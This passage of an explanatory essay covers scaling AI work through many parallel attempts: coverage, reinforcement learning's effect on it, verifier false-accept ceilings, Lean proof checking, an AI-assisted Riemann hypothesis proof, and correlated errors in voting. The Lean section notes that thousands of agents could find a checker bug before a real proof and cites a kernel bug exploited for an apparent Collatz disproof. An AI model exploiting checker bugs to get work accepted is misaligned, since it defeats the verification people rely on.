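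These rates are far higher than the one-in-10,000 chances that would call for thousands of threads. The 56 failures are harder to interpret because each conjecture had only two to five attempts. A problem with a *p* of one third fails three times in a row about 30 percent of the time, so one or two of the 56 may be no harder than the conjectures that were solved once in three attempts. If many of them were that easy, at least one would very probably have been solved. For the rest, *p* could be 1 in 50 or 1 in a billion, and there is no way to tell which from these data.

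Parallel attempts save time even when success is certain. The six successful attempts to disprove the same conjecture took 5 to 19 hours, averaging about 11. If those six had run at once, the first disproof would have come after 5 hours. This is a small example of reading 1, the same result sooner.

### Ability or rare luck

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts may have reasoned its way to the solution or stumbled on it. Coverage can't distinguish the two in the limit because, as Brown and colleagues note, any model that gives every possible text some probability will solve every problem with unlimited attempts. That includes a program choosing tokens at random, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular 500-token proof is 1 in 10^2500. In theory, then, *p* is rarely exactly zero, but it is commonly too small for any feasible number of attempts.

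At realistic numbers of attempts, most rare successes seem to come from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. For 24 of 25 such grade-school math problems, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning throughout. The same was true for five of six such problems from a harder competition set.

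Success can also be less rare than a single announcement suggests. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), seven of eight independent trials produced a correct disproof of a well-known conjecture about sums and products of real numbers. The eighth ended with an incomplete argument, which the model did not present as finished. When *p* is near 0.9, a second thread guards against the first one failing, but a thousandth adds almost nothing. Without such repeats, readers can't estimate *p* from an announced result, because developers seldom disclose how many attempts failed, a complaint the mathematician Terence Tao made about AI mathematics in a 2026 lecture.

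### What reinforcement learning does to coverage

Developers train a reasoning model from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. This raises the success rate of a first attempt, but it could also remove some of the variety that makes repeated attempts useful.

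Yue and colleagues found signs that it does. Models trained this way did much better than their base models on one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Training on the output of a stronger model, by contrast, widened coverage.

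A later statistical check weakened this finding without overturning it. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine trained models, including four from the original debate. Several appeared to fall behind their base models, but only one did so by more than chance would easily explain, and that result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing nine models. Limits on answer length had also distorted some comparisons, because base models give rambling answers that hit the limit more often.

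Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems, with a generous limit and 128 attempts at each problem. Two trained models with 1.5 billion weights led their base model by 8 and 11 points with one attempt, but trailed it by 2 points with all 128. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no reliable loss.

The loss came from very few problems, and most other hard problems became easier. The base model had solved two competition problems at the same rate, 14 times in 128. After training, one of the small models solved the first 105 times but never solved the second. About 3 percent of the problems became locked like the second one, usually because the model kept repeating one wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of these problems, the model finished correctly only 17 percent of the time.

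Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems whose correct solutions are so rare that none appears among the few attempts made during training, which leaves nothing to reward. Keeping the model close to its base on these problems improved both first-attempt accuracy and coverage at large *N*. A modified training method in *Flat-RLVR* (2026) had a similar effect on a small mathematics model. At 256 attempts, ordinary training had lost 6.3 percent of problems and gained 5.4 percent, while the modified method had lost 2.8 percent and gained 6.3 percent. These figures are averages over five problem sets, three of which have only 30 problems each, so the exact values are uncertain.

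Liu (2026) argues in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that some loss is unavoidable. Liu models training as moving probability among a fixed set of strategies. If each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems, any gain in first-attempt success must lower the chance of solving some problem. If the hardest problems also depend on strategies that do poorly on average, the base model must overtake the trained model at large *N*. The theorem follows from its assumptions, but the main assumption, that training cannot create new strategies, is what the empirical debate is about.

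Some trained models stay ahead of their base models as attempts increase. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), three training methods beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 32, although in Yang's results the base model often overtook the trained one only after more attempts than that. *AuXSpec* (2026) provides stronger evidence from a model with 27 billion weights that turns descriptions of programs into specifications a computer can check. Given 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3 percent of problems at least once after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7 percent before. After training, it solved 33 problems it had not solved before and failed on one it had.

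A developer therefore probably loses little on average by repeating the trained model instead of its base. In Yang's largest experiment, four trained versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model fell behind their base after about 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts they trailed by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, and there was firm evidence that the base had really overtaken only one of the four. But on a locked problem, 10,000 threads of the trained model may all fail where a few dozen attempts by its base would have succeeded.

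The clearest evidence that repeated attempts can't always replace training comes from long tasks that use tools. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents kept their lead over the base model as the number of attempts grew, as long as each attempt allowed enough steps. The trained agents were better at recovering from mistakes. After researchers deliberately inserted an error, the trained agents completed 38.5 percent of coding tasks, compared with 22.9 percent for the base model. Their individual steps were no better on average, and the base model would often have taken similar ones.

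A long task can be very unlikely to succeed even when each step is fairly likely to. If a task takes 100 steps and a model chooses a suitable one half the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, a complete run succeeds about once in 10^30 attempts. That is far more attempts than any practical number of independent threads could make. If a checker could recognise each good step and other threads could continue from it, the task would take about 200 attempted steps on average.

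## Checking and selecting among many answers

High coverage is of little use without a way to tell which attempts are correct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98 percent coverage on MATH with 10,000 attempts at each problem, but Iyengar finds that the model's most common answer is right only about 43 percent of the time, and more attempts barely change this. On more than half the problems, at least one attempt is correct but the most common answer is wrong.

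Better selection needs a verifier to accept or reject each candidate answer. The verifier can be a proof checker, a test suite, a judging model or a person, and its error rate determines how many attempts are worth making.

### The precision ceiling

As before, *p* is the chance that one attempt is correct. Let *τ* be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability *τp*, and wrong and accepted with probability *f*(1 − *p*). The chance that the verifier accepts it at all is the sum of these:

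*s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the operator submits one of the accepted answers at random. This amounts to going through the attempts in random order and submitting the first one that the verifier accepts. The chance that it accepts at least one of *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. An accepted answer is correct with probability *τp*/*s*, however many rejected ones came before it, because the attempts are independent. Iyengar's formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer multiplies the two:

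*S*(*N*) = (*τp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, and success approaches the precision ceiling:

*τp* / (*τp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If a verifier accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 1 percent of wrong ones, the ceiling is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0099), or about 49 percent, when *p* is 1 percent. It falls to about 1 percent when *p* is 0.01 percent. The table shows the ceiling for other false-accept rates, with *τ* still at 0.95.

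| Chance of success per attempt | *f* = 1 in 100 | *f* = 1 in 10,000 | *f* = 1 in a million | *f* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 49% | 99% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 90% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 49% | 99% | 100% |

The ceiling is about half when *f* equals *p*, and it falls quickly as *f* rises above *p*. Thousands of independent threads are most useful on problems that only one attempt in thousands solves, so they need a verifier that accepts far fewer than one in thousands of the wrong answers.

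With 10,000 attempts and *p* at 0.01 percent, coverage is 63 percent. If *f* is 1 percent, the verifier accepts about 100 wrong answers and, on average, one correct one, so a random choice among them is right about 1 percent of the time. Using only the first 450 attempts would work almost as well. If *f* is zero, the chance of submitting a correct answer is 61 percent, only slightly below coverage. Even if this verifier rejected half of all correct answers, the operator could make up for it by doubling the number of attempts.

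A leaky verifier is still useful as a filter, and one has cut 10,000 candidates to about 100 for a better checker to examine. It also does little harm over a few attempts. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most *N* × *f*, which is 5 percentage points for five attempts and an *f* of 1 percent. A verifier that seems reliable in everyday use can therefore fail badly when thousands of threads depend on it.

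*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different theory, about the most efficient way to turn one probability distribution into another. For a procedure that keeps drawing answers until the verifier accepts one, its result simplifies to the same ceiling. Both derivations assume that attempts at a problem are independent, so a model that keeps producing near-copies of one wrong answer may do worse or better than the formula predicts.

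### Tests that accept wrong programs

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured how much this matters. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier, then used a much larger set of tests to determine which of the accepted programs were correct.

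Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted but faulty program a penalty. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free. It could be zero for a weak model whose faulty programs subtracted more value than its correct ones added.

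The best number of attempts is small because the tasks left after a few attempts are mostly those with a low *p*, where an answer that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?* They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution, and human experts then examined a sample of the accepted solutions.

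| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to human experts | Wrong, according to a 32-billion-weight judge | Wrong, according to a 72-billion-weight judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3 to 4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

In nearly every group, the judging models missed at least half of the errors that people found, so a developer who audits a checker with another model may greatly overestimate the checker's reliability.

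Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the original tests. The share that passed rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models had more faulty programs among their accepted answers, because Iyengar's percentages are shares of all wrong programs, not of all accepted ones. A strong model writes few wrong programs, but those few are nearly right, so many of them pass.

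Suppose the strong model is correct 90 percent of the time and the weak one 10 percent, and that every correct program passes. With the measured false-accept rates, about 3 percent of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12 percent of the weak model's. The strong model's output is more trustworthy overall, but its wrong programs are more likely to pass, and the false-accept rate *f* has to be measured again whenever the model changes.

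### When more judges help

When answers can't be checked with tests, developers often ask another language model to judge them. One way to reduce the effect of a single judge's mistakes is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. If each of nine judges independently accepted a wrong answer 25 percent of the time, the majority would accept it only about 5 percent of the time.

Real judges are far from independent. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judging models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer, and more votes on such an answer only make a false acceptance more certain.

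Whether extra judges raise the ceiling depends on what they do to both kinds of acceptance. Let *T*₁ and *F*₁ be the rates at which one judge accepts correct and wrong answers, and *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ the rates for a majority of *k*. The vote lowers the ceiling if

*F*ₖ / *F*₁ > *T*ₖ / *T*₁

that is, if it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. On MATH-500, going from one judge's verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, a factor of 1.05. The acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, a factor of 1.03. The ceiling fell on 61 percent of problems, although the average across all of them hardly changed, and the extra verdicts were mostly a waste of money.

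On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same nine verdicts reduced false acceptances by 25 percent and increased true ones by 7 percent. The ceiling rose on 86 percent of questions. The gain in correct submissions grew with the number of attempts, from 1.2 percentage points with four to 4.8 with 64. Judges disagreed more often about wrong answers to these questions, so the majority could overrule those who were mistaken.

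Choosing the highest-scoring answer can work better or worse than choosing a random accepted one. On MATH-500, selecting by a score that combines many weak verifiers gave a correct answer on 86 to 93 percent of problems, compared with 81 percent for the judges. On GPQA it did so on about 43 percent, below even a single judge. The operator has to try both methods on a sample with known answers to find out which suits a task.

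Strict checking can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts. In Iyengar's analysis of an agent that fixes software bugs, a single unfiltered attempt was correct 32.5 percent of the time. Requiring a judge's approval lowered this to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt.

### What Lean checks

A proof checker comes closest to an *f* of zero. To use the proof checker Lean, an author writes a precise statement of the theorem and a proof of it, both in code. The statement can use definitions from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. The author also records the exact versions of Lean and its libraries. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that this lets other people compile the same project.

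The proof may contain short commands that tell Lean to search for a step or fill in routine algebra. Lean expands these into a complete record of the inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference against fixed logical rules. The kernel rejects any inference that breaks a rule, whether a person, a language model or a faulty search program proposed it.

A Lean file that compiles can still fail to prove what its author claimed. The statement may differ from the intended theorem, or the author may have added the difficult part as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Rute (2025) warned in the Lean community's online forum that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A mistake such as assuming contradictory conditions can also make the theorem vacuously true. A malicious author could use Lean's features to change how Lean interprets the statement.

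The *comparator* tool protects against most of these problems. Someone who doesn't rely on the proof's author writes a trusted theorem statement in a separate file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in an isolated sandbox and exports the result as plain data. According to Lean's reference manual, it replays that data through the kernel outside the sandbox and compares the proved statement with the trusted one. According to Lean's documentation for the tool, a successful run guarantees that the statements match, the proof uses only permitted axioms and the kernel accepts it. These guarantees still depend on the kernel being correct.

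In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, according to the developers' explanation quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix an hour after another researcher reduced the bug to a short example and reported it. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the bug could also get past *comparator*.

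Lean's false-accept rate is therefore tiny but above zero, which matters more as the number of threads grows. Thousands of agents searching for anything the checker accepts might find a bug in it before they find a proof. Checking with separate kernels reduces this risk, because a disagreement between them can expose an error that one alone would miss. Lean's developers list kernels written in different programming languages (Lean, 2026). One of them, the Rust kernel nanoda, did not have the July bug, but Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

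### How mathematicians checked the Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a particular function and determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

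The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to trust because Alpöge had not written it himself. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they and others built the theory of these functions in Mathlib, including the statement of the hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to Mathlib's. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

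Dozens of people compiled the files without finding an error. Volunteers then exported the proof as inert data, so that no hidden code in the original files could interfere, and ran several checkers on it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that the checker nanoda accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps for five of them. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that nanoda validated 1,484,729 declarations in a separate check by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo.

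The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof on 21 November, one day after the release. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid argument. The theorem could be false only if every checker had an error that this proof happened to trigger.

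Until recently, writing a proof in Lean was a serious obstacle. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* quotes the mathematician Floris van Doorn's estimate that formalising a one-page textbook proof took several days or even weeks. Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, explains that researchers call the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human version's the "de Bruijn factor". In some fields it was so large that few people attempted formal proofs. Claude and Alpöge formalised their whole argument within four days of reaching its last result. When models can also write the formal version, thousands of threads can submit proofs to a checker that takes minutes on each one.

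### A correct proof that nobody understands

Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood the proof when the checkers accepted it. An attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The kernel tests every inference the same way, so its verdict doesn't show which of more than a million declarations contain the important ideas. The mathematician James Maynard observed that establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it is true.

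By early December, a team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević had written the first article that sets out the proof in ordinary mathematical language, a task some mathematicians had expected to take years. It took a few days with AI tools the team had built for mathematics, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. AI can evidently speed up explanation too, though other mathematicians still have to read and understand the result.

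Formal recognition takes longer still. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that in early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the solution, moved the Riemann hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to its list of active ones. The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. Other researchers can already use it, but they can't yet easily borrow the proof's methods, which is often the main benefit of a great proof.

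### Which kinds of work can be checked

Checking took unusually little effort in this episode. Most work has no equivalent of a kernel. The table ranks common kinds of work roughly from the easiest to check reliably to the hardest.

| Kind of work | What checks it | Typical time for one check | How a wrong answer gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | Seconds to hours | The statement isn't the intended one |
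| Code with a formal specification | Proof checker | Seconds to hours | The specification leaves something out |
| Code with tests | Test suite | Seconds to hours | The tests miss a case |
| Proof in ordinary language | Expert reader | Days to years | The reader overlooks a gap |
| Experimental finding | Repeated experiment | Days to years | Chance or a flawed set-up |
| Strategy | What happens afterwards | Months to decades | Luck looks like good judgement |
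| Writing | Readers | Minutes to hours | Readers disagree about what is good |

Some work can be made easier to check. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes the verification of cryptographic code already written for practical use. Software translates the code into Lean, libraries supply a mathematical specification of what it should do, and AI provers write proofs that the code meets the specification. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by an AI prover cannot make faulty code pass. People still have to make sure that the specification describes what they want.

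Checking answers by experiment is harder because each check takes time and the results are noisy. A test at the usual 5 percent significance level has an *f* of 0.05. If it detects 80 percent of real effects, and one in a hundred proposed ideas is correct, the precision ceiling is about 14 percent. Thousands of agents proposing hypotheses would mostly produce false discoveries unless someone repeated the experiments or used a stricter threshold.

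A strategy is usually tried only once, and nobody sees what the alternatives would have led to. Writing is quick to read, but readers' preference for one version doesn't make it correct. Parallel threads can still help with both by producing more options, as long as nobody treats a judge's favourite as a verified success.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI considers a future in which models solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. These two views are compatible, because making many attempts helps most at the top of the table.

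### Human review as a bottleneck

If the automatic verifier accepts some wrong answers, a person has to check every answer it accepts. Reviewers who can check *R* answers a week can keep up with only *R*/*s* attempts a week, where *s* is the share of all attempts the verifier accepts. Suppose 0.01 percent of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts 1 percent of wrong answers. Ten reviews a week are then enough for about 1,000 attempts. If the verifier accepts only 0.01 percent of wrong answers, the same reviewers can keep up with about 51,000. A better verifier therefore makes more threads useful without adding reviewers.

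Reviewers were already scarce before AI began producing research mathematics. Some fields have fewer than a dozen specialists, according to Spektrum. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, asked the formalisation community to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure it was right. The community took half a year to confirm it.

The number of results is now growing much faster than the number of people who can read them. OpenAI released 706 results at once in October 2026. If a specialist needed two weeks to study each one, studying them all would take 27 years, and few specialists could study more than a small share of them. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objects that mass-producing results passes the burden of analysis to people who will get no credit for it (Geekweek, *Wyścig o milion dolarów z AI. Matematycy wątpią w sens dalszej pracy*,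 2026).

People have less to check when machines do part of the checking. For an earlier result about the zeta function, two Anthropic mathematicians studied what Claude's findings meant and how they related to previous work, while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version that passed *comparator*. This let the mathematicians concentrate on the findings' significance without having to find every possible error by hand.

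People also have to read a theorem's formal statement to confirm that it means what they think it means, which Lean's manual makes a condition of trusting any check. They only have to do this once, however many threads then try to prove the theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had done this before the search began. Most engineering and business problems have no formal statement, and writing a precise one can take as much expert judgement as reviewing the answers.

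## Why copies of one model fail together

Without a good verifier, an operator can take a vote among the threads or average their estimates, so that one thread's error cancels another's. This works well if the errors are independent. But threads of one model tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions, so adding more threads usually stops helping after the first few.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

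The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the standard argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose *N* jurors choose between two verdicts. Each is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. As *N* grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. The chance of a wrong majority is at most

*e*^(−2*N*(*p* − 1/2)²)

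If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 98 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is wrong less than once in 400 million cases. But if each juror is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

Threads that don't communicate meet the independence condition on any single question, because each makes its own random draws. But *p*, the chance that a thread answers correctly, varies from question to question. If a model that averages 60 percent on two-option questions has a 60 percent chance on each one, a majority vote among 1,001 threads gets almost all of them right. If it instead always answers the same 60 percent correctly and always misses the rest, the vote scores 60 percent however many threads take part.

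The error correlation, *ρ*, shows where a model lies between these extremes. It is the correlation between two threads' records of right and wrong answers over a set of questions. For separate samples from one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič give it as

*ρ* = Var(*p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

where *m* is the average of *p* over the questions and Var(*p*) is its variance. The first model above has a *ρ* of 0 and the second a *ρ* of 1. A high *ρ* therefore doesn't mean that the threads influence one another. It means that the model finds some questions easy and others nearly impossible.

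### The effective number of threads

Averaging *N* independent votes divides their variance by *N*. If every pair of votes has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*. The effective number of threads is the number of independent threads whose average would vary just as much:

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this correction for surveys, in which people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers. As *N* grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/*ρ*.

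| Error correlation | 10 threads | 100 threads | 10,000 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number describes how much a vote's outcome varies, not how accurate it is. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on half of a set of two-option questions and 60 percent of the time on the other half. The correlation *ρ* between its threads is 0.12, so 10,000 threads have an effective number of about eight, yet their majority is almost certain to be right on every question. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if shared causes of error never push the voters' accuracy below one half, correlation only slows the majority's convergence on the right answer. If accuracy does fall below one half on some questions, the majority keeps getting those questions wrong no matter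 how many voters are added.

The discount also doesn't apply to coverage on a single question, where one correct attempt is enough. Threads that add almost nothing to a vote can still be very useful for generating candidate proofs for a proof checker.

### A vote settles on the most common answer

When a question has more than two possible answers, one can win the vote without a majority. A model has some probability of giving each answer, and as the number of threads grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches that probability. The vote therefore converges to the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

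Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time. A vote of 100 threads is then right about 4 percent of the time, and a vote of 1,000 almost never. If the wrong answers are instead scattered, with none given more than 5 percent of the time, a large vote is almost always right even though 70 percent of the threads are wrong.

This limit explains why voting turned almost none of the gain in coverage into a gain in accuracy in experiments that Fortuna and Bertalanič published in September 2026. The table shows their results for each question set, averaged over 13 models with 3 to 20 billion weights.

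| Question set | One thread | Vote of 30 | At least one of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 34.3% | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| GSM-Hard, the same with larger numbers | 18.0% | 19.1% | 28.9% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 29.7% | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| MMLU-Hard, academic knowledge | 52.4% | 52.9% | 67.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 83.1% | 83.7% | 88.4% |

The average *ρ* was 0.78, which makes 30 threads worth about 1.3 independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič also predicted each vote's accuracy by drawing answers at random from the model's distribution for each question. Across 650 combinations of model, question set and team size, the predictions were off by half a percentage point on average. This is strong evidence that the model's most common answer, rather than a failure of teamwork, limits the vote's accuracy.

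Going from one thread to a vote among 30 raised accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points for the two models that reasoned before answering, and by no more than one point for any of the others. Wrong reasoning can lead to many different answers, so a single wrong answer is less likely to dominate the vote.

Voting did more for a stronger reasoning model in a 2026 olympiad competition. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) ran eight threads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on each of 50 problems. Voting raised accuracy from 69 percent for a single attempt to 79 percent, or an average of 39.3 problems solved. The competition's organisers found that 20 attempts would include a correct answer to about 45 problems, and 100 attempts to about 49. Voting recovered part of this available gain, and a good verifier could have recovered most of the rest.

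Adding voters can even lower accuracy when they share a fixed amount of hardware. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, going from 8 threads to 32 lowered Nitarach's score from 31 problems to 26. All the threads ran on one GPU with a five-hour limit, so adding threads left less time for each.

### Averaging leaves the shared error in place

Estimates might seem better suited to crowds than votes, because one guess that is too high can offset another that is too low. For threads of one model, each estimate's error is the sum of two parts. One is the model's average error on that question, *b*, which all its threads share. The other is random scatter with variance *σ*², which differs from thread to thread. The expected squared error of an average of *N* estimates is

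*b*² + *σ*² / *N*

so extra threads reduce only the second term.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured both parts on questions that call for a rough calculation. One question was how far the people of Australia would stretch if they joined hands in a line. The reference answer is about 46 million metres. Five copies of a small Qwen model multiplied the population by an arm span, but four then reported a figure about a tenth of their own product. The average was ten times too low, and adding more copies would not have corrected it.

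Across ten of their models, the shared part made up 87 percent of the squared error, with errors measured in powers of ten, so averaging reduced the typical error by only about 6 percent. In November the two researchers repeated the test with 15 models of up to 72 billion weights in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). Teams of 30 reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent and at most 5.4 percent. If each model's errors had been equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

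All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which pulled their answers towards about a million. This bias explained only about a sixth of the shared error, and the rest was specific to each question.

Averaging worked better when the answers varied more. On 15 questions about how many objects were in a container, it reduced gpt-oss-20b's error by 22 percent. None of the models used long reasoning, so these results may understate how much averaging can help current frontier models.

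### Do larger teams escape the limit?

The effective number levels off only if *ρ* stays the same as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether it does. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people contribute less each as their group grows. The study models the correlation in a team of size *N* as *cN*^(−*β*), where *c* and *β* are constants to measure. This gives a scaling law for the share of the team that counts:

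*N*_eff / *N* = 1 / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*^(−*β*))

If *β* is 0, the effective number levels off at 1/*c*. If *β* is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing as *N*^*β*, more slowly than the team. If *β* is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to team size. The formula closely fitted all 44 combinations of model, task and way of working, and measurements on teams of up to five predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of 12 percent or less. An operator can therefore estimate the limit from a small team before paying for a large one.

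When copies of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model read and revised one another's answers, the limit was between 1.2 and 1.8 effective agents on three question sets. Without any exchange, the variety of answers on GSM-Hard kept growing as copies were added, with *c* at 0.43 and *β* at 0.25. If that curve held far beyond the data, 10,000 threads would provide as much variety as about 23 independent ones. But much of this variety came from different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured which threads were right instead of what they answered, the effective number on GSM-Hard stopped growing even without exchange.

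Stronger models had lower limits in the teams that exchanged answers. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights had a limit of about 1.0 on MMLU-Hard, compared with 1.2 for the smaller one. A stronger model gives the same answer more consistently, so a second thread adds less even though each thread is more useful on its own.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Different models also share errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave competition problems from MATH-500 to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 (5.2 percent) of the 330 problems that every model attempted, so no method that picks one of the models' answers, such as voting, could have scored above 94.8 percent. The best single model scored 83.6 percent.

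Chen's models of the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.1 to 2.3 percent of the problems. Correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors, all three could be wrong together on none of the questions or on a quarter of them. To find the limit for a group, an operator has to count its joint failures on questions with known answers.

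Whether all models fail together also depends on the format of the question. Chen found that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When the models had to answer 79 such questions without seeing the options, they all failed on 10. With four options, at least one of several dozen models will probably pick the right one, if only by luck. Research problems seldom come with options, so multiple-choice tests overstate what a varied team can do.

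A vote can also score lower than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

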